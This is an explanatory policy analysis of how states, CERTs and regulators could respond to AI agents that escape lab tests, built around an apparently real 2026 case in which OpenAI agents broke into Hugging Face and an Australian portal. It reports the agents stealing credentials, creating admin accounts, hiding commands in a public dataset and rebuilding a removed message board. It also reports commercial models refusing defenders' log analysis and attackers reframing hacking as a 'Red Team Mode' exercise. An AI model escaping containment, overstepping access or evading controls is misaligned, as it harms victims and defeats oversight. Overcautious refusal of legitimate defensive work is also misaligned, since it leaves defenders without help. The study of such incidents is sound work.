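The directory is for governments, so OpenAI could not have used it to warn Australia about the Medicare breach. If OpenAI had told an American agency, that agency could have tried the directory, provided both countries had named contacts. OpenAI waited weeks before writing, and the directory would not have shortened that delay.

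### What states have said about AI

The working group that met from 2021 to 2025 discussed AI mainly as a tool for attackers and defenders. Its final report notes that large language models have made malicious activity easier, for example by generating malware and deepfakes. The report also calls for safe and secure AI systems and training data, but its passage on AI does not directly address unintended actions.

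The article on AI and the UN's role reports that the European Union and several developing countries wanted to prioritize emerging AI threats. The United States and Israel opposed addressing them in detail because they considered the subject outside the group's mandate.

A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, replaced the working group in 2026. It decides by consensus and held its first substantive session in New York from July 20 to 24. On July 21, during that session, OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack.

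According to the United Nations transcript of that week's debate on threats, the Netherlands warned that agentic AI was speeding up the development of threats, and Greece mentioned the misuse of autonomous cyber tools. Japan called for a response to attackers who use advanced models. Australia described how AI helps malicious actors with deception, propaganda and planning. In these statements, none of the four delegations raised the possibility that an agent might attack without anyone directing it. One had broken into Australia's Medicare portal a month earlier, but the government did not hear about it until September.

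New Zealand wanted the forum to focus on what AI means for cybersecurity and not to duplicate the UN's other work on AI. An AI agent that disables a power grid would seem to fall within even that narrow scope.

A new norm on AI accidents is unlikely soon. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) describes a lasting split between states that want to implement the existing norms and states that want new norms or binding rules. At the July session, the United States rejected any new binding agreement, while Russia pressed for one, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (NAMIB, 2026). Under the consensus rule, either country can block the other's proposals.

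Smaller changes are more likely to succeed. The forum's two expert groups, one of which covers threats, norms and law, are due to meet from December 7 to 11, 2026. Egypt has proposed that the groups work through realistic cases with experienced specialists, and an escaped AI agent would be a good case. States are still discussing a voluntary template for messages between contacts. They could use it to say that a government may ask for help when the cause of an incident is unknown or unintended, so that B would not have to allege malice to get an answer.

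## How computer emergency teams contain an incident across borders

State B's national computer emergency response team (CERT) can write to a colleague in State C within an hour or two of the outage, while the foreign ministry may need a day to find the right official in State A. CERTs receive reports of intrusions, work out how the intruder got in, advise victims on what to disconnect, and warn others who have the same weakness. Many have little power to give orders at home and none has any abroad, so their work across borders depends mostly on goodwill.

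### The Morris worm and the first CERT

The first CERT was set up in response to an experiment that went wrong. On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) onto the internet. He wanted it to spread quietly and expose weak security. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, but an administrator could have protected a machine by faking a positive result, so Morris made the worm copy itself one time in seven even when the result was positive. He underestimated how often the worm would run this check, and the copies piled up until computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. A common but very rough estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet.

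Once Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm. According to the appeals court that later upheld his conviction, the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Some administrators had also disconnected their machines for safety, which cut them off from emails about how to stop the worm. Within weeks, the US defence research agency DARPA set up a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University so that everyone would know whom to call in the next emergency.

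In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked how OpenAI's case differed from the Morris worm, which he called "also an experiment that escaped the lab". One difference is that Morris released his worm on purpose and was surprised only by how fast it multiplied, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its agents contained. In both cases, the engineers trying to stop the damage had to work without help from the people who had started the experiment.

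### Contacts, labels and networks

In 1989 another worm spread through NASA's network, and response teams struggled to coordinate. The following year they founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which now has several hundred member teams in more than 100 countries. Members are not obliged to help each other, but a new team needs existing members to sponsor it, so an engineer in B can write to a stranger in C knowing that other teams have vouched for the stranger's team.

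Politics can still disrupt cooperation between computer emergency response teams (CERTs). FIRST, the global forum for these teams, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Schneier thinks that if the model that attacked Hugging Face had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. In such a crisis, communication between the two countries' CERTs would be especially valuable but also quite likely to stop.

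CERTs use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to tell each other how far a piece of information may travel. FIRST maintains the current version, which has these labels:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | Those people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
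| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

CERT-EU, the team that serves the EU's institutions, puts TLP:CLEAR on threat briefs meant for the public. A message about a live intrusion at a power company would more likely carry TLP:AMBER, so that C's CERT could show it to the hosting company. The labels are a convention without legal force, so a team that ignores them mainly risks receiving less information in future incidents.

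Under UN norm 13(k), states should not harm the systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. The rule about a state's own teams matters more here, because the national teams of Britain, Canada and Australia are all part of intelligence agencies (GCHQ in Britain's case). An engineer in C may well wonder who else would read the records sent to such a team. The UN's 2021 guidance suggests that governments publicly promise not to misuse their teams. The norm covers only what a state does or knowingly supports, so it would not help B if the lab's agent broke into B's CERT by accident.

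The European Union has put some of this cooperation into law. Its CSIRTs Network links the member states' technical teams and CERT-EU. A separate network, EU-CyCLONe, links the national authorities that manage cyber crises and connects the technical teams with ministers. It is meant for large-scale incidents, which EU law defines as those that exceed one member state's capacity to respond or significantly affect at least two. A nine-hour blackout in B alone might not qualify. If B and C are both members, their CERTs can already communicate through the CSIRTs Network, but it does not extend to a lab in the United States. Members can also withhold information on national security grounds.

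In January, the European Commission proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a more active role in both networks (EuRepoC, 2026). On July 7, ENISA (2026) published recommendations to help national authorities "face machine-speed threats". It had revised them in May and June using comments from both networks.

### The outage, hour by hour

Suppose that everyone involved in the invented case is competent and fairly quick.

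In the first hour, the distributor's engineers lose their control system and don't know whether equipment has failed or someone has broken in. They switch to manual operation, find the foreign address in their logs, block it and call B's CERT. That call is required by law in some countries and voluntary in others. The evidence is most at risk at this stage, since even a restart can erase traces held only in a computer's memory.

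By the second hour, B's CERT has looked up the address in a public register, which lists a hosting company in C but not the customer renting the server. It writes to C's CERT and asks it to isolate the server, copy its disk, and list its recent connections. The request must include the exact time of each connection, because cloud companies quickly reassign addresses to new customers. C's CERT has no obligation to answer, and it may have no staff working at night or a long queue of similar requests.

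Around the fourth hour, C's CERT reaches the hosting company, which finds that the server is only relaying instructions from elsewhere. The company usually cooperates voluntarily at this stage. A careful company disconnects the server and keeps the disk, because hastily deleting everything would stop the relay but destroy the evidence of where the instructions came from. Some hosts would ignore the request. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* summarises a joint warning issued in November 2025 by several countries' agencies about such "bulletproof" hosting companies, which rent servers to criminals. An escaped agent is less likely to end up with one of these. The agents in the Hugging Face case used whatever systems they found open, including those of respectable companies.

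The relay can be worth the effort. While fighting off the intruder, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine they were using as a base. According to the company's summary, quoted by Schneier, it used those logs to reconstruct the attack and matched the agents' actions to records from its own platform. The logs on a server in C might similarly contain much more about the attack than any records in the distributor's control room.

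By the sixth hour, the relay's records point to A. AMBER does not let B's CERT send them to a third country's team, so B may need C's permission first. A's CERT then has to find out which lab was using the address in the records. If the address belongs to a large cloud company, that company knows which customer was using it but may refuse to say without a legal demand. A's CERT could save time by phoning the few labs that run such tests and asking each whether any of its agents has been in contact with the server in C.

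The last step is to persuade the lab to stop the run. Unless country A's law allows shutdown orders, the lab can refuse or spend a long time checking before it acts. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to the right test and decided not to stop it. But the activity was scanning inside OpenAI's own network, and a report of a blackout would be much harder to dismiss.

Even a willing lab may need hours to stop its own AI system. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In between, agents stole hundreds of passwords and keys and took full control of one of the company's own servers. OpenAI also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and close 311 software repositories where they had been leaving messages. The company reported that all work with that family of models was shut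 down by July 23, but then found one more version running and shut it down on July 29.

On this schedule, the distributor's engineers restore the power. The foreign CERTs mainly help by keeping the agent from returning and by finding out how it got in before it reaches another distributor.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection

In the real case, the two companies found the link themselves. OpenAI's investigators had traced a file used in the attack on OpenAI's own systems to an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping stolen material. The files there included Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about them on July 20. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as a request for help revoking them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because the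 intruder in its systems had taken them.

The match between two credentials was very unlikely to be a coincidence, because Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's internal package server in its investigation. The credentials alone could have matched by coincidence, since leaked passwords circulate widely.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face had OpenAI's hostname in its records, though it is unclear when it noticed the name or understood what it meant. OpenAI had the stolen credentials, but could not tell from them alone that Hugging Face's intruder was its own agent. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face and knew whom to write to. A lab in country A is unlikely to be a customer of a power distributor in country B, so the two would probably need CERTs to compare their evidence. CERTs were set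 up to do this, and they can do it for organisations that have no reason to contact each other.

None of the companies' published accounts mentions a national CERT taking part, though one may have helped in private, as these teams often do. Hugging Face went to law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* identifies the law enforcement agency as the FBI. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and directly notified the owners of the other affected services.

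The public documents from computer emergency teams and similar bodies date from after the Hugging Face incident. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), published on July 21, was a news bulletin for Thai readers based on Hugging Face's disclosure. In *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident*, OT-ISAC told operators of industrial equipment, including the kind that runs power grids, that most of them had nothing specific to do unless they depended on Hugging Face or used autonomous AI themselves.

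The Medicare case suggests that leaving CERTs out can delay a response. OpenAI's warning sat unread in an inbox for public tips. Australia's national cyber security centre takes calls around the clock and would probably have found the right person at Services Australia the same day.

### Commercial models refused to read the logs

Hugging Face first sent its logs of the attack to leading commercial AI models for help analyzing them, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model.

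The company turned to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Beijing firm Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and identified which credentials the intruder had touched. Knowing this probably made it easier to recognise OpenAI's two credentials on July 20. Because the model ran locally, the analysis sent no stolen passwords outside the company.

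The episode soon prompted a policy debate. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used it to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. A narrower fix is to approve defenders individually. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face only after the attack was over, by adding it to a programme that gives security teams fuller use of its models.

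B's CERT would need to get such approval from a foreign company before the outage. Even then, it could lose access for reasons unrelated to B. In June the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5, and Tom's Hardware puts the interruption at 18 days. Csernatoni and Pawlak urge the EU to depend less on American frontier models in general. For a CERT, the cheapest precaution is to have a capable model tested and ready on its own machines, as Hugging Face recommends. Using a Chinese model may trouble some governments, but a model running on a computer with no outside connection can't send the logs anywhere.

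### What changes when the intruder is a model

The most obvious change is speed. The agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters over a single weekend, and each worker they took over checked for new commands every five seconds. Emails between three CERTs are slow by comparison, even when everyone replies within the hour. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that agents try more ways in, replace failed ones faster, and leave defenders far more evidence to interpret. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that organisations should know whether they can spot an AI in their network and shut it down fast.

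The agents also worked from many short-lived sandboxes. Blocking one address does little against that, and by the time C's CERT asks about a machine, it may no longer exist. The agents controlled the Hugging Face workers without connecting to them directly. They left commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, and the workers fetched them. If an agent did something similar in B, the engineers might see only traffic to a familiar website and have no foreign address to report.

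Its motive would also be hard to infer. Investigators often guess who an intruder is from what it takes. Card numbers suggest criminals, and defence plans suggest a foreign state. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, noticed that the intruder there was browsing cybersecurity datasets, which a human thief could not easily sell. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The only customer content it opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with security tests, which in hindsight was a good clue to its motive. B would have no such clue, because a power distributor holds no test answers and a disabled control system looks like sabotage.

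If a lab is running the agent, it can end the attack everywhere, including on machines that no CERT has found. That makes the attack easier to contain than one by a criminal gang, which can rent another server when CERTs take one down. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. If A's CERT had a phone number for those staff, it could call them to start the same procedure.

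*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who believe that established controls can largely contain the risks from AI. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) quotes new CISA guidance on freely available tools that let AI agents carry out attacks. CISA finds that these tools increase the speed of attacks and the number of targets, but do not change the methods attackers use or the flaws they exploit. OpenAI likewise writes in its report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

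The Hugging Face attack supports them on defending a single network. The agents relied heavily on leaked passwords and excessive access rights, and familiar precautions work against both. But better passwords in B do not make C's CERT answer sooner, and the number of requests may grow. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, warned in November of a possible "avalanche" of attacks if autonomous hacking becomes cheap. A CERT that can handle ten foreign requests a night might miss an important one if it receives a thousand.

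### When nobody can stop every copy

If the agent uses a model with downloadable weights, the developer cannot halt the run, because it cannot switch off other people's copies. A's CERT could still ask the developer how the model tends to behave, but the attack would continue until someone found the computer running the agent.

Attacks using such models are already under way, though the known cases involve people misusing the models. Otto describes a campaign, observed by Italy's cybersecurity agency, in which attackers used DeepSeek Harness, a framework for running agents. They had added a "Red Team Mode" that instructed the model to treat hacking as a practice exercise. One agent assigned tasks to five others, and together they compromised many systems within hours. In the same period, Switzerland confirmed its first intrusions involving an AI agent, and the victims included operators of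 critical infrastructure.

Against these attacks, CERTs have to go back to warning victims, getting flaws fixed and having servers disconnected one at a time. Agencies cooperate on the warnings, and CISA issued its guidance jointly with Canada's cyber centre. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that many criminals still struggle to run the free tools and are looking for tutors and uncensored models. He expects that someone may start selling the attacks as a hosted, pay-per-use service. That would put them within reach of many more people, but it would also give CERTs a central set of servers to find and take down, as long as the hosting company responds to their requests.

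## Who must report an AI incident, and to whom

The outage in State B could require four reports. The lab might have to tell its own government in State A, a foreign regulator in a market where it sells its models, and the power distributor. State A might then have to tell State B, though the law is least developed on reports between governments. In 2026 labs reported to American officials, the European Commission and their victims, sometimes months late and not always because the law required it.

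### Telling the home government

All four labs behind the 2026 break-ins are American, and the reporting laws written for AI in the United States are state laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. There are four categories:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
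- A catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply this definition to the Hugging Face attack and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. Even that may not fit, because the agents may have used every available means of solving their task without hiding anything. The exclusion for tests probably did not apply, since OpenAI was measuring hacking skill and had not designed the test to provoke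 deception. The requirement of catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

Later details slightly strengthen the case for deception. According to Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI staff said at a security conference in August that the agents had rebuilt their shared message board within two days of the company removing it. Rebuilding the board looks like subverting a control, though not necessarily through deception.

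The hypothetical blackout might not be reportable in California either, because 40 million euros in damage is far below the billion-dollar threshold. But if the power cut stopped a home ventilator and injured the patient, the lab would have to report it as a loss of control of a model that caused bodily injury. The duty to report would then depend on an injury in country B that the lab is unlikely to know about.

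When the duty applies, California allows 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The reports need little more than a date and a short summary. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services. The office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

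Arnold and Llerena object that developers must already know how dangerous an incident was before they have to report it, even though reports are meant to help people find that out. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, including events involving unreleased models. That seems right, since a short summary takes a company very little effort.

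Federal cyber reporting rules put the duty to report on the victim. A 2022 law known as CIRCIA directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours. A hacked American power company would have to report, but a lab whose agent had hacked a company in B would not. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has its own reporting duty but excludes structured testing. If courts read that exclusion broadly, it could cover most of the break-ins of 2026, which happened during tests.

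### Telling a foreign regulator

An American lab that offers its models in the European Union must follow the EU's AI Act. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market. These providers must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Where appropriate, they must also report to national authorities.

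Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

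Even if B is an EU member, the word "irreversible" is a problem for it. B's power came back after nine hours, so the lab could argue that the disruption was serious but reversible. B would have a stronger case if it relied on the 40 million euros of damage as serious harm to property.

The deadlines for these reports are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Act does not set a number of days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused.

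| What the model caused or helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, and a reasonable suspicion that its model was involved is enough to start it, as ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, explains for the two-day deadline. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause, which is much more than California requires.

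Even a two-day reporting deadline is far too slow for a nine-hour blackout, but deadlines would matter more after an intrusion that nobody noticed. OpenAI had documented its agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal by August 12. If a five-day deadline had applied, a regulator would have known by August 17, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms. The duty would fit B's case poorly anyway, because a general-purpose agent under test is not a product sold for a high-risk use.

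### Did the EU duty cover the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI could have raised two objections to reporting the Hugging Face attack: the attack was not serious enough, and the research model had never been on the European market.

The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify as serious under the Act than under the Code. Nobody died, Hugging Face is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, and stolen code and passwords may or may not be serious harm to property. The Code, however, sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and an intruder with administrator access to several clusters is a clear example of one. A company that had signed the Code would find it awkward to argue that such a breach was not an incident. Meta, which had not signed, could more easily argue this about its own model's break-in.

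Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on models before their release. Küsters argues that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty because of this exemption and because Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. He calls the gap structural, since companies run their most demanding tests before release.

One reply to him is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out. Another is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed environment and affects real systems. A third is that, under Recital 115 of the EU AI Act, a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model" should be reported. Recitals help courts interpret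 a law but do not create duties by themselves.

The first reply is probably enough for the Hugging Face attack. The duty falls on the provider of the model, and it is hard to see why turning off the safeguards should end that duty, though OpenAI could argue that it was running Sol without them and in a form it never sold. Herbosch also considers the incident reportable.

If the research model had been the only one to escape, Küsters would have much the stronger argument. In a similar case at Anthropic, an internal research model broke into one company's application. An agent that disables a power grid may well be an unreleased model too, because labs test new models for hacking skills before selling them.

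In practice, OpenAI did report the attack. According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Commission official told reporters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and published the next day, so it reported well within the five-day deadline. It is less certain that Anthropic did. It identified its first three cases on July 24, which would put its deadline at July 29, and it published on July 30.

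OpenAI did not report all of its other incidents. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the company had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on the software store RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company also had not reported that its agents turned a German-language website into a message board. OpenAI said that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. The Act leaves room for that reading because it does not make clear how serious an incident has to be.

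### What the Commission did next

The reporting duty already applied in July, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask for a model's withdrawal from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the Commission gave the office 38 more staff for the work.

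In late August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to a Commission spokesman cited in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first time the Commission had used its new powers.

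Requests about the break-ins followed in October. Virkkunen announced at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. Months after the attacks, the Commission was still trying to learn whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

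On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If so, the Commission may avoid deciding whether the companies reported properly, but it will still have to deal with the research exemption.

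### Telling the victim

The AI Act's reporting duty and the three American state laws require a lab to report to public authorities, not to the organisation its agent broke into. A regulator may pass the warning on, but B's distributor might reasonably expect to hear from the lab itself, which knows which of the distributor's passwords are compromised.

Europe's older laws on cybersecurity and data protection do not fill this gap, because they mostly require the victim to report. Under the NIS2 directive, an energy company that suffers a significant incident must send its national authority or CSIRT an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that loses control of personal data generally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, notes that a report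 under the AI Act does not replace the GDPR notification.

These rules depend on the victim knowing it has been hacked, and Services Australia did not know. The 72 hours start only when the victim becomes aware. The lab may be the only party that knows, and whether it tells the victim depends largely on conscience, contracts and fear of being sued. A CERT can pass on a warning only if the lab decides to send one.

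A short rule would fix much of this. A lab that finds its agent has entered someone else's system would have to tell the owner, or the owner's national CERT, within a few days. This would add little work, since the lab needs to investigate the intrusion anyway. The difficulty is reaching the owner, as Anthropic found with one of its first three victims.

### Telling another state

Even if the lab reports everything to A's government on the first day, A has no general treaty duty to notify B. The UN norms are not binding, and states disagree about whether the *Corfu Channel* duty to warn applies in cyberspace. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles require a state to notify others of an emergency "without delay", but they cover only harm with physical causes.

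The EU has a firmer rule for its own members. When a significant incident concerns two or more member states, NIS2 requires the authorities of the state that received the report to inform ENISA and the other affected states. This would help if A, B and C were all members, though the process would probably begin with the distributor's report in B, not the lab's in A.

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States use this provision, because the AI Office may soon have information about American labs that American officials lack. B could ask for the same arrangement, but EU regulators could still decide not to share what they know. A small country without an agreement may never learn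 that the information exists.

### When an incident should cross the threshold

If states accepted a duty to tell each other about AI incidents, they would need to decide which ones to report. The framework by Gomez and colleagues, which they assessed against the rules in force in April 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far. It sorts incidents into *escalate* (other countries need to coordinate a response), *alert* (they should share information or offer support) and *discard* (no international response). The table shows how the framework's eight criteria apply to the outage in B.

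| Criterion | The invented outage |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Yes, but at first only the lab can know |
| 2. Do existing rules exclude this area, such as military AI? | Not clearly; perhaps under a defence contract |
| 3. Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Yes, if escaping the sandbox is loss of control |
| 4. Does it share a root cause with recent incidents? | Probably |
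| 5. Has a recognised harm reached the "severe" level? | Harm yes, severity uncertain |
| 6. Does containment need other countries? | Yes, A and C |
| 7. Is there permanent damage that affects other countries? | Probably not |
| 8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that others share? | Yes, if the same flaw exists elsewhere |

The outcome depends mostly on whether the lab lost control of the model, because loss of control is enough by itself for escalation. If the lab could still have switched the model off, the escape may not count as loss of control, and the outcome would then depend on severity. A nine-hour outage that ended in full recovery might fall short of "severe" and lead only to an alert.

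Gomez and colleagues deliberately left intent out. Responders can rarely establish it in the first hours, and they do not need to know it to decide whether other countries should act. The International Health Regulations likewise require a state to report a dangerous outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Leaving intent out is the right choice for AI agents, and it would spare B the argument over whether an accident can be "malicious".

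The first two criteria are a bigger problem for B, because on the first day it does not know that AI was involved, and the procedure discards any incident with no established AI cause. In the researchers' tests, it discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin partly because nobody had confirmed that AI played a role. The lab or A's government therefore has to run the procedure, since B cannot usefully do so itself.

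The second criterion keeps any exclusions already in the law. A lab could try to use the AI Act's exemption for research and testing, and if that worked, the framework would exclude the kind of accident that has happened most often. A government adopting these criteria should state that the research exemption ends when an agent reaches someone else's system.

Numerical thresholds could make severity easier to judge. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms use several: more than 100,000 clients affected, over 24 hours of disruption, at least two member states involved, or losses above 100,000 euros. The outage in B easily exceeds the thresholds for customers and losses, but not for duration. The American state laws also use numerical thresholds, but set them so high that a serious blackout may not count. A lab is usually the first to see a danger but the last to learn of any resulting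 damage, if it learns at all. Gomez and colleagues criticise both the EU's AI rules and SB 53 for waiting, in most cases, until harm has occurred.

The fourth criterion, on shared causes, would have been useful in 2026, when models from all four labs broke into systems during tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. Each incident looked fairly small by itself, and each company knew mainly about its own. A body that received reports from all four might have spotted the pattern before the end of summer. No such body exists, and no binding AI rule requires companies to report near misses, such as the agent's failed attempt to break through OpenAI's package server in May.

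### What states agreed after Chernobyl

The obvious model for a duty between governments to report AI incidents is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station more than a thousand kilometres away, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only that evening. States adopted the convention five months after the explosion, and it came into force that October.

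The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border in amounts that could affect safety in another state. The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It reports the time, place and nature of the accident, then any information that would help others protect themselves. Each party keeps a 24-hour contact point. The duty does not depend on fault, and a state must notify even if no harm has yet occurred abroad.

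Applied to AI, this would require A to warn B and C as soon as it learned that an agent had escaped and might be in their systems. A would pass on the addresses the agent had used, the passwords it held and the flaws it was exploiting, which is almost exactly the information B needs.

AI incidents differ from nuclear accidents in three ways. First, radiation is easy to detect and its source can be worked out from the wind, which is how Sweden discovered the Soviet accident at Chernobyl. An AI agent's traffic leads only to a rented server, so B may never find out that A kept quiet, and A has less to fear from doing so. Second, a nuclear state knows where its reactors are and usually hears from their operators quickly, whereas a government may learn about an AI lab's accident from the newspapers. A treaty between states would therefore be of little use without a domestic law that makes labs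 report to their own government first. Third, A may not know whom to warn, because an agent on the internet could be in any country.

The convention has gaps that an AI treaty might copy. The state of origin decides whether a release is significant enough to report, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. States would probably insist on a similar exception for military AI, which would let A stay silent if the lab had been working for A's defence ministry.

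### False alarms, secrecy and blame

The most practical objection is that governments would receive more reports than they could handle. Labs run enormous numbers of tests, and agents misbehave in many of them. If every attempt to leave a sandbox led to a diplomatic message, officials would soon stop reading the messages. Küsters makes a similar point about monitoring inside the labs, where a warning sign that appears across millions of runs is of little use as a warning.

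A narrower reporting trigger deals with most of this. If the duty had covered only actual break-ins, the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first review would have produced at most six reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice, then a full report once the company has dealt with the emergency. The company could withdraw the notice if it turned out to be wrong.

Secrecy is harder to get around. A useful warning may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, and if the warning leaks, criminals can use the flaw against every distributor with the same equipment. Labs worry about trade secrets, and governments worry about revealing what their own agencies know. Illinois limits what officials can share about companies' internal use of AI, even with other parts of the American government. The nuclear convention allows a state to provide information in confidence, and an AI agreement could do the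 same. In an emergency, A could tell B which equipment to disconnect without explaining how the agent got in. That would keep the flaw secret for a while, though B's engineers would probably work it out from their own logs.

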